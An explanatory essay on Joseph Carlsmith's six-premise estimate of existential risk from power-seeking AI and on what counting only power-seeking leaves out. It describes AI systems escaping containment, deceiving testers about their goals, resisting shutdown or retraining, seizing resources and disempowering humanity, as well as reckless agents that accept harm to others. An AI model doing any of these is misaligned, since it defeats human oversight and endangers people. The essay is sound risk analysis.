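# Estimates of AI existential risk that count only power-seeking systems

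## The six-premise estimate of existential risk from AI

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. This includes human extinction, and many writers also count a future in which people survive but permanently lose any say over what happens. Some researchers give a single overall probability of such a catastrophe, while others break it into a chain of premises, estimate the probability of each premise given the ones before it, and multiply the probabilities.

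The best-known multiplied estimate is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, released the report in April 2021 and put it on the preprint server arXiv in 2022. He asked how likely it is that, by 2070, AI systems with faulty objectives will seek power over people, get it, and so cause an existential catastrophe. His answer in 2021 was about 5%, which excludes every way AI might cause a catastrophe other than through power-seeking systems. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers, or their children, can expect to live long enough to find out whether the claims were true. His numbers do not represent an institutional view of Open Philanthropy, as he said when he announced the report in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021).

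### The systems the estimate is about

Carlsmith limits the argument to what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems.

*Advanced capability* means that the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks which, done very well, give significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, military and political strategy, hacking and persuasion. Many smaller systems working together can meet the condition. He deliberately made it weaker than "human-level AI" or "superintelligence" because he wanted a threshold that a dangerous system would have to pass, and he accepts that some systems above it would pose little threat.

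*Agentic planning* means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. MuZero, which learns a model of a game such as chess or Go and uses it to plan its moves, qualifies. So do the Go program AlphaGo and, as far as Carlsmith could tell, some self-driving cars, but thermostats and forest fires do not. Writing a business plan on request does not by itself qualify a language model, because the model may not be choosing its outputs to further any objective. A system that has no standing goals and plans only when given a task still counts.

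A system has *strategic awareness* if the model it plans with represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over humans and the real environment. As a rough test, Carlsmith asks whether the system could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go, and Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars lack it too.

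These conditions follow from the argument Carlsmith wants to test. Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power, because power helps with most goals. A system can act on that reason only if it makes plans and understands how power would help it carry them out. Carlsmith says that the use of abstractions such as planning and objectives is one of the likelier ways for the whole argument to mislead.

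### The premises and the reasons for the numbers

The premises use two more terms. *Misaligned behaviour* is unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives rather than from mistakes. If a trading system tries to make money but loses it by misjudging a stock, its behaviour is unintended but not misaligned. Carlsmith's picture of misalignment is closer to an employee stealing from the company. A system is *PS-aligned* if it does not engage in misaligned power-seeking, which means active efforts to gain or keep power, unintended by its designers, that arise from problems with its objectives. It is "practically" PS-aligned if it avoids such behaviour on the inputs it will actually receive, whatever it might do on others.

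The six premises are listed below in plain words, each with Carlsmith's credence, his subjective probability that the premise is true given that all the earlier ones are.

1. By 2070 it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned than to build ones that would not be but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
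4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in misaligned ways and with high impact, say more than $1 trillion of damage between them: 65%.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Carlsmith argues less for premise 1 than for the others. His 65% estimate rests mostly on forecasting work that Open Philanthropy had already done, including a model by Ajeya Cotra that gave more than 65% to "transformative AI" by 2070. He also cites a 2017 survey of AI experts, whose answers depended heavily on the wording. Their median probability that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066 was above 30% or above 50%, depending on how the question was put. For the full automation of labour by the same date, they gave 3% or 10%.

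Carlsmith uses the word "incentives" broadly in premise 2. If people will pay for tables and the cheapest tables to make are flammable, he counts that as an incentive to make flammable tables, even if every buyer would be just as happy with a fireproof one. Similarly, developers might end up building APS systems because training methods happen to produce them. His main reason for the 80% is that planning and a broad understanding of the world seem useful for so many tasks. The remaining 20% reflects his distrust of that intuition. People have often reasoned that because humans use some ability to do a task, machines will need it too, and he thinks such claims have a poor record. Collections of specialised systems might perform most of these tasks instead.

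Carlsmith gives premise 3 one of his two lowest credences. He expects it to be very difficult to build an APS system that would never seek power under any physically possible circumstances. Practical PS-alignment is a weaker requirement, though, and he can imagine that training hard against visible power-seeking would help a lot, provided people keep some control over what the systems can do and where they run. The premise also requires that misaligned systems be easier to build than aligned ones and still be tempting to deploy. A system might be tempting because it pretends to be better aligned than it is. Carlsmith regards this as possible but fairly specific, since the system has to care about being deployed, gain enough from it, and escape detection by people who are looking for exactly this. Developers could also misjudge a very profitable system, or deploy it knowing the danger because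 a rival would otherwise get there first.

Once premises 2 and 3 hold, someone is building systems that would misbehave and that others want to use, so Carlsmith's credence goes back up to 65% for premise 4. It is not higher mainly because he expects smaller failures to come first and alarm people, and because companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. The $1 trillion threshold is roughly six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which he puts at about $160 billion.

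The 40% on premise 5 reflects how far damage equal to six Hurricane Katrinas is from the disempowerment of everyone. Disempowerment here means that nearly all humans permanently lose control over their future. This doesn't require a single machine to rule the world. Carlsmith compares it to the position of chimpanzees, who have no power over the planet even though no one human or institution governs it. He thinks people may well contain the failures and change their laws and practices after each one if capabilities grow slowly, but they may not have time if AI development is itself increasingly automated.

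For premise 6, he follows the philosopher Toby Ord in treating an existential catastrophe as a drastic loss in the value of the paths that civilisation could realistically take. He admits that he has not thought much about this premise. The 5% of doubt allows for the possibility that the systems that took over would create something good. He does not assume that humans should keep power forever. He thinks sharing it with AI systems might turn out to be right, but that people should make that choice knowingly.

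### Where the other 95% goes

A credence that is conditional on the earlier premises answers a narrower question than it seems to. The 40% on premise 5 is not Carlsmith's probability that AI will disempower humanity. It is his probability of that outcome *supposing* that APS systems are feasible, that people want them, that safe ones are much harder to make, and that deployed ones have already done a trillion dollars of damage. He gives that whole situation a probability of only about 13.5%. Multiplying credences of this sort is exact. It does not assume that the premises are independent, because each number already takes the earlier premises into account:

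0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or 5.1%.

One early reader told Carlsmith that this meant being about 95% sure that no such catastrophe would happen, which the reader thought was far too confident. Carlsmith replied that 5% might be too low, but might also be too high. The 95% is the sum of the probabilities of six outcomes, one for each premise that could be the first to fail. Each probability is the chance that all the earlier premises are true, multiplied by the chance that the next one is then false. In the seventh possible outcome, all six premises are true and the catastrophe happens.

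| Ending | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are not feasible by 2070 | 0.35 | 35% |
| Feasible, but no strong incentives to build them | 0.65 × 0.20 | 13% |
| Strong incentives, but PS-alignment is not much harder | 0.52 × 0.60 | 31.2% |
| PS-alignment is much harder, but no high-impact power-seeking | 0.208 × 0.35 | 7.3% |
| High-impact power-seeking, but no disempowerment | 0.1352 × 0.60 | 8.1% |
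| Disempowerment, but no existential catastrophe | 0.0541 × 0.05 | 0.3% |
| Existential catastrophe | 0.0541 × 0.95 | 5.1% |

*Arithmetic from Carlsmith's credences; rounded figures.*

The 95% combines the probabilities of several different outcomes, rather than being one confident forecast that things will go well. More than a third of the total probability is the chance that the technology does not arrive in time. Including that chance, there is a 79.2% probability that at least one of the first three premises fails, and none of those premises requires a deployed system to have done serious harm. The same credences give a 7.9% chance of catastrophe if APS systems do become feasible, and about 25% if premises 1 to 3 all hold.

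The first six endings all count as non-catastrophic in the model. In the sixth, Carlsmith judges that the outcome itself is not a catastrophe. The other five count that way because the calculation does not follow a world any further once one premise fails in it. The 13% ending may still include very capable non-APS AI throughout the economy, and in the 8.1% ending power-seeking systems have already done more than $1 trillion of damage.

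### How firmly Carlsmith holds the number

Carlsmith's estimate is not very robust. When he put low and high values on the premises, the product ran from about 1% to about 40%, and in the April 2021 draft the low end was 0.1%. His central estimate also moved between roughly 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. A product of six probabilities should be expected to vary this much. Six premises at 86% each multiply to about 40%, and six at 46% each to about 1%, and few people could defend their probability for any one of these premises to within twenty points.

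He adds two doubts about the exercise as a whole, both of which suggest a lower figure. The story feels to him like a very specific way for the future to go, and such visions are generally wrong. Also, most of the people he talks to about it were already worried about AI.

The opposite objection is that the estimate commits the multiple-stage fallacy, the alleged error of reaching a low probability by splitting a claim into many steps and giving each too little credence. Carlsmith takes this seriously, granting that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability and may fail to imagine properly what the world would be like if the earlier premises had come true. He replies that when a claim isn't split up, people can overlook how many things have to happen for it to be true. As a check, he restated the argument with three premises. He kept 65% for feasibility, gave 35%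 to the difficulty of alignment without first assuming strong incentives, and gave 20% to everything from there to catastrophe. These multiply to 4.6%, close to the original estimate. The check is weak, as he more or less says himself, because he tried to make the two versions agree and was by then used to thinking in six steps.

The 5% is also a lower bound for power-seeking systems alone, because they could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises is false. Someone might accidentally deploy a dangerous system that was not attractive to deploy. Researchers might build APS systems out of curiosity, without a strong incentive, or systems that fall short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. Carlsmith would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases. In replies to readers, he said that premises 4 to 6 are part of basically any scenario of this type, so the gaps are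 mostly in premises 2 and 3. He also said he did not see the uncovered scenarios making up more than about half of the risk. His one or two points would be between a sixth and somewhat over a quarter of the enlarged total, well below that limit.

In May 2022 he added a note to the report raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he did not specify there which credences had changed. Certainty about premise 1 would raise the product only to 7.9%, and certainty about premises 1 and 2 together would raise it to 9.9%. Shorter timelines alone therefore cannot explain the change. He must have become more pessimistic about at least one premise from 3 onwards, unless he was also giving more weight to scenarios outside the chain.

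Forecasts of the technology did change in those years. Carlsmith had cited the forecasting platform Metaculus, where the median forecast in April 2021 for the first publicly known general AI system was 2038. By September 2023, according to Riley Harris's *Summary: Existential risk from power-seeking AI by Joseph Carlsmith* (2023), the median for the first "weakly general" system was 2027. Neither milestone is the same as an APS system, but a reader who uses them as a guide would put premise 1 above 65%.

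Harris was summarising a shorter essay that Carlsmith drew from the report for an Oxford University Press collection. Carlsmith also released the essay as a recording titled *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*. Harris says the essay keeps the estimate of more than 10% by 2070 but applies it to three events instead of six premises. Harris suggests reading it as a rough quantitative model into which people can put their own, quite different probabilities.

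In November 2025, Carlsmith moved to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he gave his most recent figure, a "double-digit" probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. This is consistent with his estimate of more than 10%, but it does not update the 2070 estimate, because it has no end date and is not limited to systems that seek power. He does not appear to have published new credences for the six premises since 2021.

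## What counting only power-seeking leaves out, and the reasons given for it

Carlsmith's estimate counts a catastrophe, however probable or deadly, only if it meets three conditions. An APS system must cause it, the harm must come from that system's objectives and not from a mistake, and the harmful behaviour must be an attempt to gain or keep power.

### What each test removes

The APS test excludes harm done by systems that lack advanced capability, agentic planning or strategic awareness. Carlsmith expects many such systems to exist alongside APS systems, and he thinks they may have large effects on the world, some of them protective. If users of a drug-discovery program that only models molecules followed one of its designs and made something lethal, the estimate would not count the harm. The test is easier to pass than it may look, though, because several specialised programs can together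 form one APS system. Carlsmith imagines a company automating its chief executive's long-term planning with programs that together try to raise earnings within the law, though none does so alone. One program generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks.

The objectives test excludes mistakes, however harmful, such as the misjudged trade in Carlsmith's stock-trading example. In a footnote, he describes Bob, who wants only to maximise the number of paper clips, and Fred, a second paper-clip maximiser whom Bob builds. Fred meets the very demanding standard of full alignment with Bob as long as he keeps trying to maximise paper clips in every physically possible situation, even if the attempt reduces their number or accidentally kills Bob.

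The power-seeking test also excludes some misaligned behaviour. Carlsmith describes an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers intend it to supply towns A and B, but a flaw in its objectives makes it send electricity only to town A during certain storms. This behaviour is misaligned and may do a lot of harm. But the system does not hack into other computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, and it does not resist when people try to take the grid away from it. Carlsmith concludes that it is therefore much less dangerous and does not threaten humanity's whole future.

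He uses "power" to mean, roughly, whatever helps many different agents pursue many different goals in a given environment. His examples of power-seeking include escaping from a contained environment, acquiring money or computing resources, making backup copies, misleading people about one's goals, resisting retraining or shutdown, and taking over factories or laboratories. He also lists hacking, so an agent that hacks only to finish its task is a borderline case.

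Premises 4 and 5 both require power-seeking, premise 4 as the cause of the trillion dollars of damage and premise 5 as the cause of the disempowerment. For scale, Carlsmith lists the costs of some past disasters, including about $770 billion for the Chernobyl nuclear accident and about $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States. An AI accident that cost $5 trillion would be well above the threshold in premise 4, but it would not count toward the premise if no system had sought power.

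If premises 1 to 3 hold and such an accident happens in a world without high-impact power-seeking, that world falls in the 7.3% ending, where premise 4 is the first to fail. This is true even if the accident kills everyone. If another system had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, the fatal accident would fall in the 8.1% ending, because the power-seeking itself never grew into disempowerment. Both endings count as non-catastrophic.

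### Reckless agents

A reckless agent accepts large risks of harm to others while pursuing a task, without aiming to gain or keep power. The table below compares two hypothetical research agents of this general kind with the grid system and with an agent that resists shutdown. Carlsmith discusses the grid system and lists resistance to shutdown among his examples of power-seeking. The comparison assumes that all four are APS systems.

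| Case | Does the harm come from its objectives? | Does it seek power? | Can it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A research agent judges a dangerous experiment to be safe and runs it | No, it made a mistake | No | No |
| A research agent knows that the experiment is dangerous and runs it anyway to finish its task | Yes, they give too little weight to harm | No | No |
| A grid system supplies only town A in certain storms | Yes | No | No |
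| An agent resists shutdown so that it can go on pursuing an objective its designers did not intend | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two research agents do the same thing with the same result, but only one of them is misaligned. A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent takes a step whenever

*B* > *w* × *p* × *H*,

where *B* is the benefit to its task, *H* is the size of the possible harm to other people, *p* is the probability the agent gives to that harm, and *w* is the weight its objectives put on the harm. The designers want *w* to be 1. Say the benefit is 5 units, the harm would be 1,000, and the true probability is 1%. A careful agent expects to do 10 units of harm and stops. An agent that wrongly believes the probability to be 0.1% expects 1 unit of harm and goes ahead, which is a mistake. An agent that knows the true probability but has a *w* of 0.1 also arrives at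 1 and goes ahead, and its behaviour is misaligned. Someone who sees only the experiment cannot tell the two apart. (Real systems need not calculate anything like this, and Carlsmith tries not to rely on the idea that AI agents maximise a utility function.)

Some agents are hard to classify even for someone who can see how they reason. An agent might never check whether the experiment is dangerous, because checking takes time and its objectives don't reward it. Its false belief that the experiment is safe is a mistake, but it holds that belief because its objectives gave it no reason to check. Carlsmith says he has no rigorous account of when unintended behaviour comes from a system's objectives, and he doubts that the line will always be deep or easy to draw. He admits a difficulty even in the stock-trading example. Given the system's false beliefs about the share, its designers would have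 been better off if it had been trying to *lose* money, so in a sense it was trying to do something they didn't want. He falls back on a common-sense reading of what the designers had in mind.

None of this affects the six-premise estimate, because neither research agent seeks power. But an estimate extended to all misaligned behaviour would include the agent that ignores the danger and still leave out the one that misjudges it.

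### How openly the estimate excludes them

Carlsmith is open about the restriction. "Power-seeking" is in his title, and in his preliminary remarks he says that there are many other ways to worry about AI, including other routes to existential catastrophe, and that he is focusing on power-seeking rather than misalignment more broadly. He gives his reasons for this focus before arguing for the premises, and he returns to the point with the grid example.

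He is most explicit in footnote 182, near the end of the report, which is attached to a passage where he considers adding a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit all the premises. He excludes scenarios that don't centre on misaligned power-seeking, such as AI systems empowering human actors in the wrong ways, or misalignment leading to existential catastrophe without power-seeking. So the extra point or two does not cover an agent that knowingly runs a dangerous experiment. He doesn't mention mistakes in the footnote. His general wording excludes them, but a reader has to work this out from a definition more than thirty pages earlier.

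The premises and the headline figure are less explicit about the exclusion. Premises 3 to 5 all mention seeking power, and Carlsmith accurately describes the final 5% as the probability of existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI, but he does not say there that he left out other catastrophes from unintended AI behaviour. A reader who assumes that any AI catastrophe would involve a power-seeking machine could take "power-seeking" as a description of the danger and not notice that it also limits what the number covers.

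People who restate the argument can easily lose this qualification. A poster from Imperial College London tells readers to multiply the probabilities of the premises and calls the result "a probability that AI systems cause an existential catastrophe". The poster also describes APS systems as posing *most* of the risk because of their power-seeking. If that is right, the product is at best a probability for most of the risk, but the wording suggests that it covers all of it.

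A LessWrong post, *AI probability trees Joe Carlsmith 2022*, has a clearer example. Its short list of premises gives the fourth as "Some misaligned systems will cause $1T of damage". A sufficiently expensive failure of the grid system would satisfy that version but not Carlsmith's. The full premise, including the missing condition, appears further down the page. The post then describes the 31% of worlds in which PS-alignment is not much harder to achieve. It calls this a great world, in which "We build PS-aligned systems and they do what we want", leaving only human misalignment to deal with. But PS-aligned systems don't necessarily do what people want. The grid system Carlsmith describes doesn't seek power, yet it leaves town B without electricity.

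Other writers have kept the power-seeking condition. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a table matching Carlsmith's premises to its own claims, which still require that misaligned systems seek power and that this disempowers humanity. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised Carlsmith's report for the Alignment Newsletter (2021). He gave the 5% as a figure for "misaligned, power-seeking AI" and called the report an investigation of the risk from AI systems that work against humans as adversaries. However, he explained the upward adjustment by saying that there can be risk scenarios that violate the assumptions, without adding that Carlsmith meant only scenarios with power-seeking, so a reader could easily take the adjusted figure to cover all existential risk from AI.

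In 2022, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours published an article on existential risks from AI that treated misaligned power-seeking as the main concern but not the only one. It has since replaced that article with a narrower one about power-seeking AI, as Qureshi (2025) explained in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*.

These examples show that the qualification is sometimes left out, but they are too few to show how often. The omission probably matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the risk is negligible, but it matters more to someone who compares Carlsmith's number with an estimate of risk from AI in general, or who uses his number to decide how much work should go into preventing accidents.

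### The argument that people would contain the other failures

Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking because he thinks it is much harder for other failures to reach an existential scale. He contrasts ordinary technological disasters with an intelligent opponent. A plane crash or a nuclear meltdown can do terrible damage, but the damage is passive. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up and contain, but it isn't trying to spread and can't plan around the people cleaning it up. A power-seeking system may do both, and may be more intelligent than the people trying to contain it.

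He argues that a system that doesn't seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, which makes the harm easier to limit, and that it won't try to keep that power when people try to take it away. He concludes that people should be able to notice the problem, contain it and correct it before it becomes existential.

The claim about resistance is true by definition, because a system that fought to keep its power would be seeking power, and Carlsmith's test would no longer exclude it. The test mostly rules out concealment too, since he counts misleading people about one's goals and resisting attempts to monitor one's behaviour as power-seeking. This helps the argument a good deal, because Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to reveal many alignment problems before deployment unless a system successfully deceives its testers. Faults should be even easier to find in a system that doesn't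 try to hide them. If some faults get through anyway, the operators can change the system or switch it off without resistance.

People would also have strong reasons to act. The pressures on companies and governments that Carlsmith cites against premise 4 apply just as much when no system is seeking power. His 40% for premise 5 implies that people have better than even odds against power-seeking systems that have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Their odds should be better still against systems that are not working against them. Carlsmith doesn't make this comparison, but it follows naturally from what he says.

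The argument is weakest on timing, and later critics concentrate there. The claim that a system has only the power it already has is reassuring if that power is small, or if the harm builds up slowly enough for someone to step in. Carlsmith concedes, when discussing systems with short-term objectives, that an extremely capable system could do a lot of harm even in a short time. He also grants that pathogens, computer viruses and "grey goo" (hypothetical self-replicating machines) resemble a power-seeking AI more closely than contamination does, because they are optimised to copy themselves, though they lack its agency and intelligence.

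He calls power-seeking the most salient route to existential catastrophe from unintended AI behaviour, which allows for other routes. He sets those aside in footnote 182 without estimating how likely they are. The containment argument is a good reason to expect the omitted risk to be smaller than the risk he counts, but it does not show how much smaller.

### Instrumental convergence and its exception

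Carlsmith could also defend the restriction by arguing that nearly every misaligned APS system will seek power, so an estimate limited to power-seeking will miss few of the misaligned ones. He could base this on instrumental convergence. In his version, when an APS system is not fully aligned, and some of its misaligned behaviour comes from strategically aware planning towards faulty objectives, people should normally assume that it is not fully PS-aligned either. This means that there will be some physically possible inputs on which it seeks power in ways its designers did not intend.

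Carlsmith explains that power is so widely useful because it gives an agent more options. An agent that prefers some outcomes to others will usually do better with more options, because one of them is more likely to lead to an outcome it prefers. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who, following Steve Omohundro, listed goals that would help many kinds of agent: staying in existence, keeping one's objectives unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources.

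Carlsmith also gives an experimental example. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, with no direct reward for touching the objects. The hiders learned to move blocks and lock them in place to keep the seekers out. The seekers then learned to get in using a ramp, and the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it inside their room. Both teams had learned to treat control of the objects as useful. Carlsmith notes that the environment was very simple, that it is unclear how much planning the agents were doing, and that the trainers were not trying to discourage this behaviour. The experiment is therefore limited as evidence about commercial systems, whose developers presumably would try to discourage unwanted power-seeking.

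Some people object that many humans make plans and understand what power is for, but are not especially power-hungry. Carlsmith replies that power-seeking depends on an agent's abilities and circumstances as well as its objectives. Most people will not devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the effort is too great for the likely return, but most would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque. This seems right, and it also shows that an agent can be disposed to seek power in some situations but never encounter them.

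Instrumental convergence is a claim about how a system would behave across all physically possible inputs, but a catastrophe happens on one particular occasion. The research agent that knowingly runs a dangerous experiment might well resist shutdown if somebody tried to stop it. If nobody tries, the experiment can cause a catastrophe without any power-seeking. Instrumental convergence could therefore be true of every misaligned APS system, and the estimate would still omit some of the catastrophes they cause.

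The hypothesis also doesn't cover mistakes. It applies to systems with problematic objectives, and the research agent that misjudges a danger may have none. Carlsmith notes that systems with good objectives also have incentives to gain power, but that their objectives can specify which ways of gaining it are acceptable. Such a system could handle power exactly as its designers wish and still be wrong about an experiment.

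Carlsmith himself describes an exception. He calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim, and says we can imagine an APS version of the grid system that plans strategically to send electricity only to town A but never considers seeking power. Training might produce systems like this, because developers will presumably select strongly against any power-seeking they can observe, and this might instil habits of thought that avoid power-seeking but leave other faults in place. He adds a closely related case in which the system's objectives are wrong in some way, but any plan involving unintended power-seeking would score badly by those objectives.

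Carlsmith doubts that the first kind of system would be easy to make. It would have to understand accurately how power could help it, yet consistently ignore this when making plans, which he calls "a delicate dance". The fact that people seldom consider murdering each other may not show that training can rule out a whole class of plans. Carlsmith points out that murder rarely serves people's objectives in the first place, partly because they care about not murdering. He expects that people would consider it more often if it regularly served their goals.

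If it turned out to be easy, he says, this would be great news for existential safety. Given the containment argument, he is right to welcome it, since people could correct the systems that remained. But there would also be more systems of the sort his estimate leaves out. Training that removes power-seeking does not necessarily make an agent more careful with experiments, so success on the problem he is worried about could greatly lower the risk he counts and leave the risk he doesn't count roughly unchanged.

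### Dropping alignment from the definition

Carlsmith mentions a way to avoid some of these distinctions. He admits that he cannot say precisely when behaviour comes from a system's objectives, and suggests that one could, if necessary, stop talking about alignment and look at unintended behaviour in general, or at catastrophic behaviour "whatever its source". Under the last definition, both research agents would count if their experiments caused a catastrophe, and nobody would need to decide which was misaligned.

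He doesn't take this route, and his footnotes suggest two reasons. One is that "catastrophic" is a poor fit for the danger he has in mind. Some catastrophic behaviour doesn't grow the way power-seeking can, and the power-seeking that matters may not be catastrophic in any single system, for example when many systems each gain some power and none is dominant.

His other reason is that a definition doesn't explain why anyone should expect the event it describes. He says one can talk about AI systems causing unintended existential catastrophes without mentioning agency or objectives, but one then has to explain why they would do so. He thinks the strongest argument, at least for the catastrophes that worry him most, is something like instrumental convergence, the idea that a capable system with bad objectives has a standing reason to take power from people. A system that makes a mistake has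 no such reason to make it worse, so an estimate that included reckless agents would need different evidence, such as how often capable agents misjudge or disregard serious hazards, and how many of them will be in a position to do irreversible damage before anyone can intervene.

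## The case for counting catastrophes without power-seeking

Carlsmith expects people to contain a system that doesn't seek power, because it will have only the power it already holds, it won't resist them, and they will have time to act. Critics of counting only power-seeking systems can dispute each of these reasons. They need to show only that accidents add enough risk to matter compared with an estimate of about 5%, even if accidents aren't the most likely way for AI to ruin humanity's future.

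### Power that people hand over

A system can have a lot of power without seeking it. People can give it control of weapons, power stations or laboratories from the start. A fault in a system that runs one region's electricity may black out the region, and a fault in one that runs a country's missiles may start a war. As Carlsmith says, the system's existing power limits the harm in both cases, but for the missiles that limit is very high.

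Carlsmith's own examples give this objection some support. When he considers whether specialised systems would be safer than general ones, he warns that a narrow APS system can still be very dangerous. One that controls automated weapons can use them, and one that is good at science can design a new virus. His concern is that such systems might seek power, but they could use the weapons or design the virus with the access their operators had given them.

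He also explains why operators would give it. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans and will design vaccines, energy technology and military strategies in return for food and entertainment. If a new pandemic broke out, the pressure to use them would be very strong, and people who held back would lose ground to business and military rivals who didn't. The danger in his story is that the chimpanzees eventually find it worthwhile to take power for themselves. But people would have the same reasons to let a chimpanzee that was merely careless do vaccine research.

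Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, make a similar argument about armies. They expect competition to push militaries towards autonomous weapons and automated cyberwarfare, where an accident could escalate before any human could intervene. They also describe an incident from the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, when American warships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine was out of radio contact, and its crew did not know whether a world war had already begun. The captain and the political officer both had to consent to firing its nuclear torpedo, and both did. Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the flotilla and happened to be on board, talked the captain out of it. The officers came close to starting a nuclear war without acquiring any power, because their navy had already given them the torpedo.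 If an automated system controlled such a weapon, there might be nobody present to stop it from firing.

The reply is that people rarely hand over this much power without conditions. They can require human approval for some actions, divide control between separate systems, or keep a system off the internet. Carlsmith discusses such controls as ways to restrain systems that might seek power, and they should work better on a system that isn't trying to get around them. It is also unclear whether the misuse of one country's weapons, or the failure of one country's infrastructure, would permanently ruin humanity's future. So this objection shows that an agent can do enormous harm without first acquiring power, but it shows that the harm would be existential only where people give an agent access to something that could by itself threaten everyone.

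### Harm that spreads by itself

An agent that accepts every correction may still start a process that nobody can stop. Suppose an agent is told to make a pile of paper clips and builds tiny self-copying machines to do it. Designing a way to stop the copying would take time, so the agent skips that step. The agent switches itself off as soon as anyone asks, but the machines keep copying themselves and eventually consume everything else.

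The agent in this story is reckless, but it is hard to describe it as seeking power. It may not be able to direct the machines once it has released them, and it ends up in a world with nothing left to use for any other purpose. Carlsmith defines power as whatever helps an agent pursue many different goals, and by that definition the agent ends up with less power than it started with. The agent is willing to be switched off, but that doesn't help anyone, because the harm no longer depends on the agent.

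To explain why errors with power-seeking systems are so damaging, Carlsmith himself compares them to an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory, which can spread quickly and become harder to contain. He thinks a building that stored a virus capable of killing nearly everyone should be able to withstand a nuclear attack. He finds the safety record at high-security biological laboratories, nuclear power plants and nuclear weapons facilities not at all reassuring.

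He means the virus as an analogy, but it works equally well as an example. If an escaped virus is a good model of a failure that people can't correct, then an AI system that lets a virus escape by mistake has caused such a failure, whether or not the system was seeking power.

The best answer is Carlsmith's, that viruses and self-copying machines lack the relevant agency and intelligence. A virus may evolve, but it can't plan a way round a quarantine or deceive the people developing a vaccine, so people can study it and expect their measures to keep working for a while. That makes it easier to fight than an intelligent opponent, and it should lower estimates of how often self-spreading harm would kill everybody. The self-copying machines would be worse, since in the story they consume everything, but nobody has built such machines and it isn't clear that anyone could. Pathogens do exist,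 but whether one could end humanity is much less certain.

### Whether people would act in time

The speed at which harm spreads can matter more than whether anyone resists the response. If the harm doubles every *d* days and an effective response begins after *t* days, it will by then have grown by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*).

If harm doubles every three days, it grows about 1,000-fold during a 30-day delay in responding and about a million-fold during a 60-day delay. Real outbreaks slow down as they run out of people to infect, so this growth can't continue indefinitely, but a delay that would be harmless with a faulty bridge might not be harmless here. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the omicron variant of Covid-19, which infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of scientists detecting and sequencing it. Early detection evidently wasn't enough to contain it,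 even though nobody had hidden it and the world had already spent two years fighting earlier variants. Omicron was nowhere near an existential catastrophe, though, so it supports only the point about speed.

People might still prevent such accidents by learning from smaller ones. Carlsmith expects early failures of power-seeking systems to serve as warnings, but he gives three reasons not to rely on them:

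- Recognising a problem doesn't solve it, and a quick fix may change the behaviour people can see without changing its cause.
- More capable systems will be better at predicting what people would notice, so there may be fewer warnings as the danger grows.
- Some developers will go ahead anyway for the sake of profit or power, or because they think the risk is small.

He compares the situation to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem is still getting worse.

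Of these reasons, only the one about fewer warnings depends on systems that hide their behaviour. The other two apply to careless agents as well. A careless agent that conceals nothing can also pass its tests and still be dangerous, because tests can miss rare disasters. Suppose an agent causes a disaster in one of every 10,000 risky tasks, on average, and the tasks are independent. It then has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 test tasks without a disaster. If people go on to give it 100,000 such tasks, the chance of at least one disaster is over 99.99%.

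This calculation somewhat understates what testers can learn, because they don't have to wait for a disaster. An agent that ignores serious hazards will probably ignore minor ones too, and much more often. Developers could watch how it handles small risks, or give it simulated large ones, and a system that isn't trying to deceive them should be just as careless in those cases. Small accidents would also create pressure for reform. Carlsmith expects high-profile AI failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. He notes that after a few well-known nuclear accidents, countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power, plausibly by more than was good for them.

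The containment argument is stronger if AI capabilities grow slowly. If they grow quickly, people may have little experience with careless agents at one level of capability before they start using more capable ones. The first serious accident might then involve an agent with access to something so dangerous that people would have no chance to learn from the mistake. This seems to be the most plausible way for the argument to fail, and it doesn't require any system to be hostile or even unusually badly designed.

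### Reckless agents, careless institutions and gradual decline

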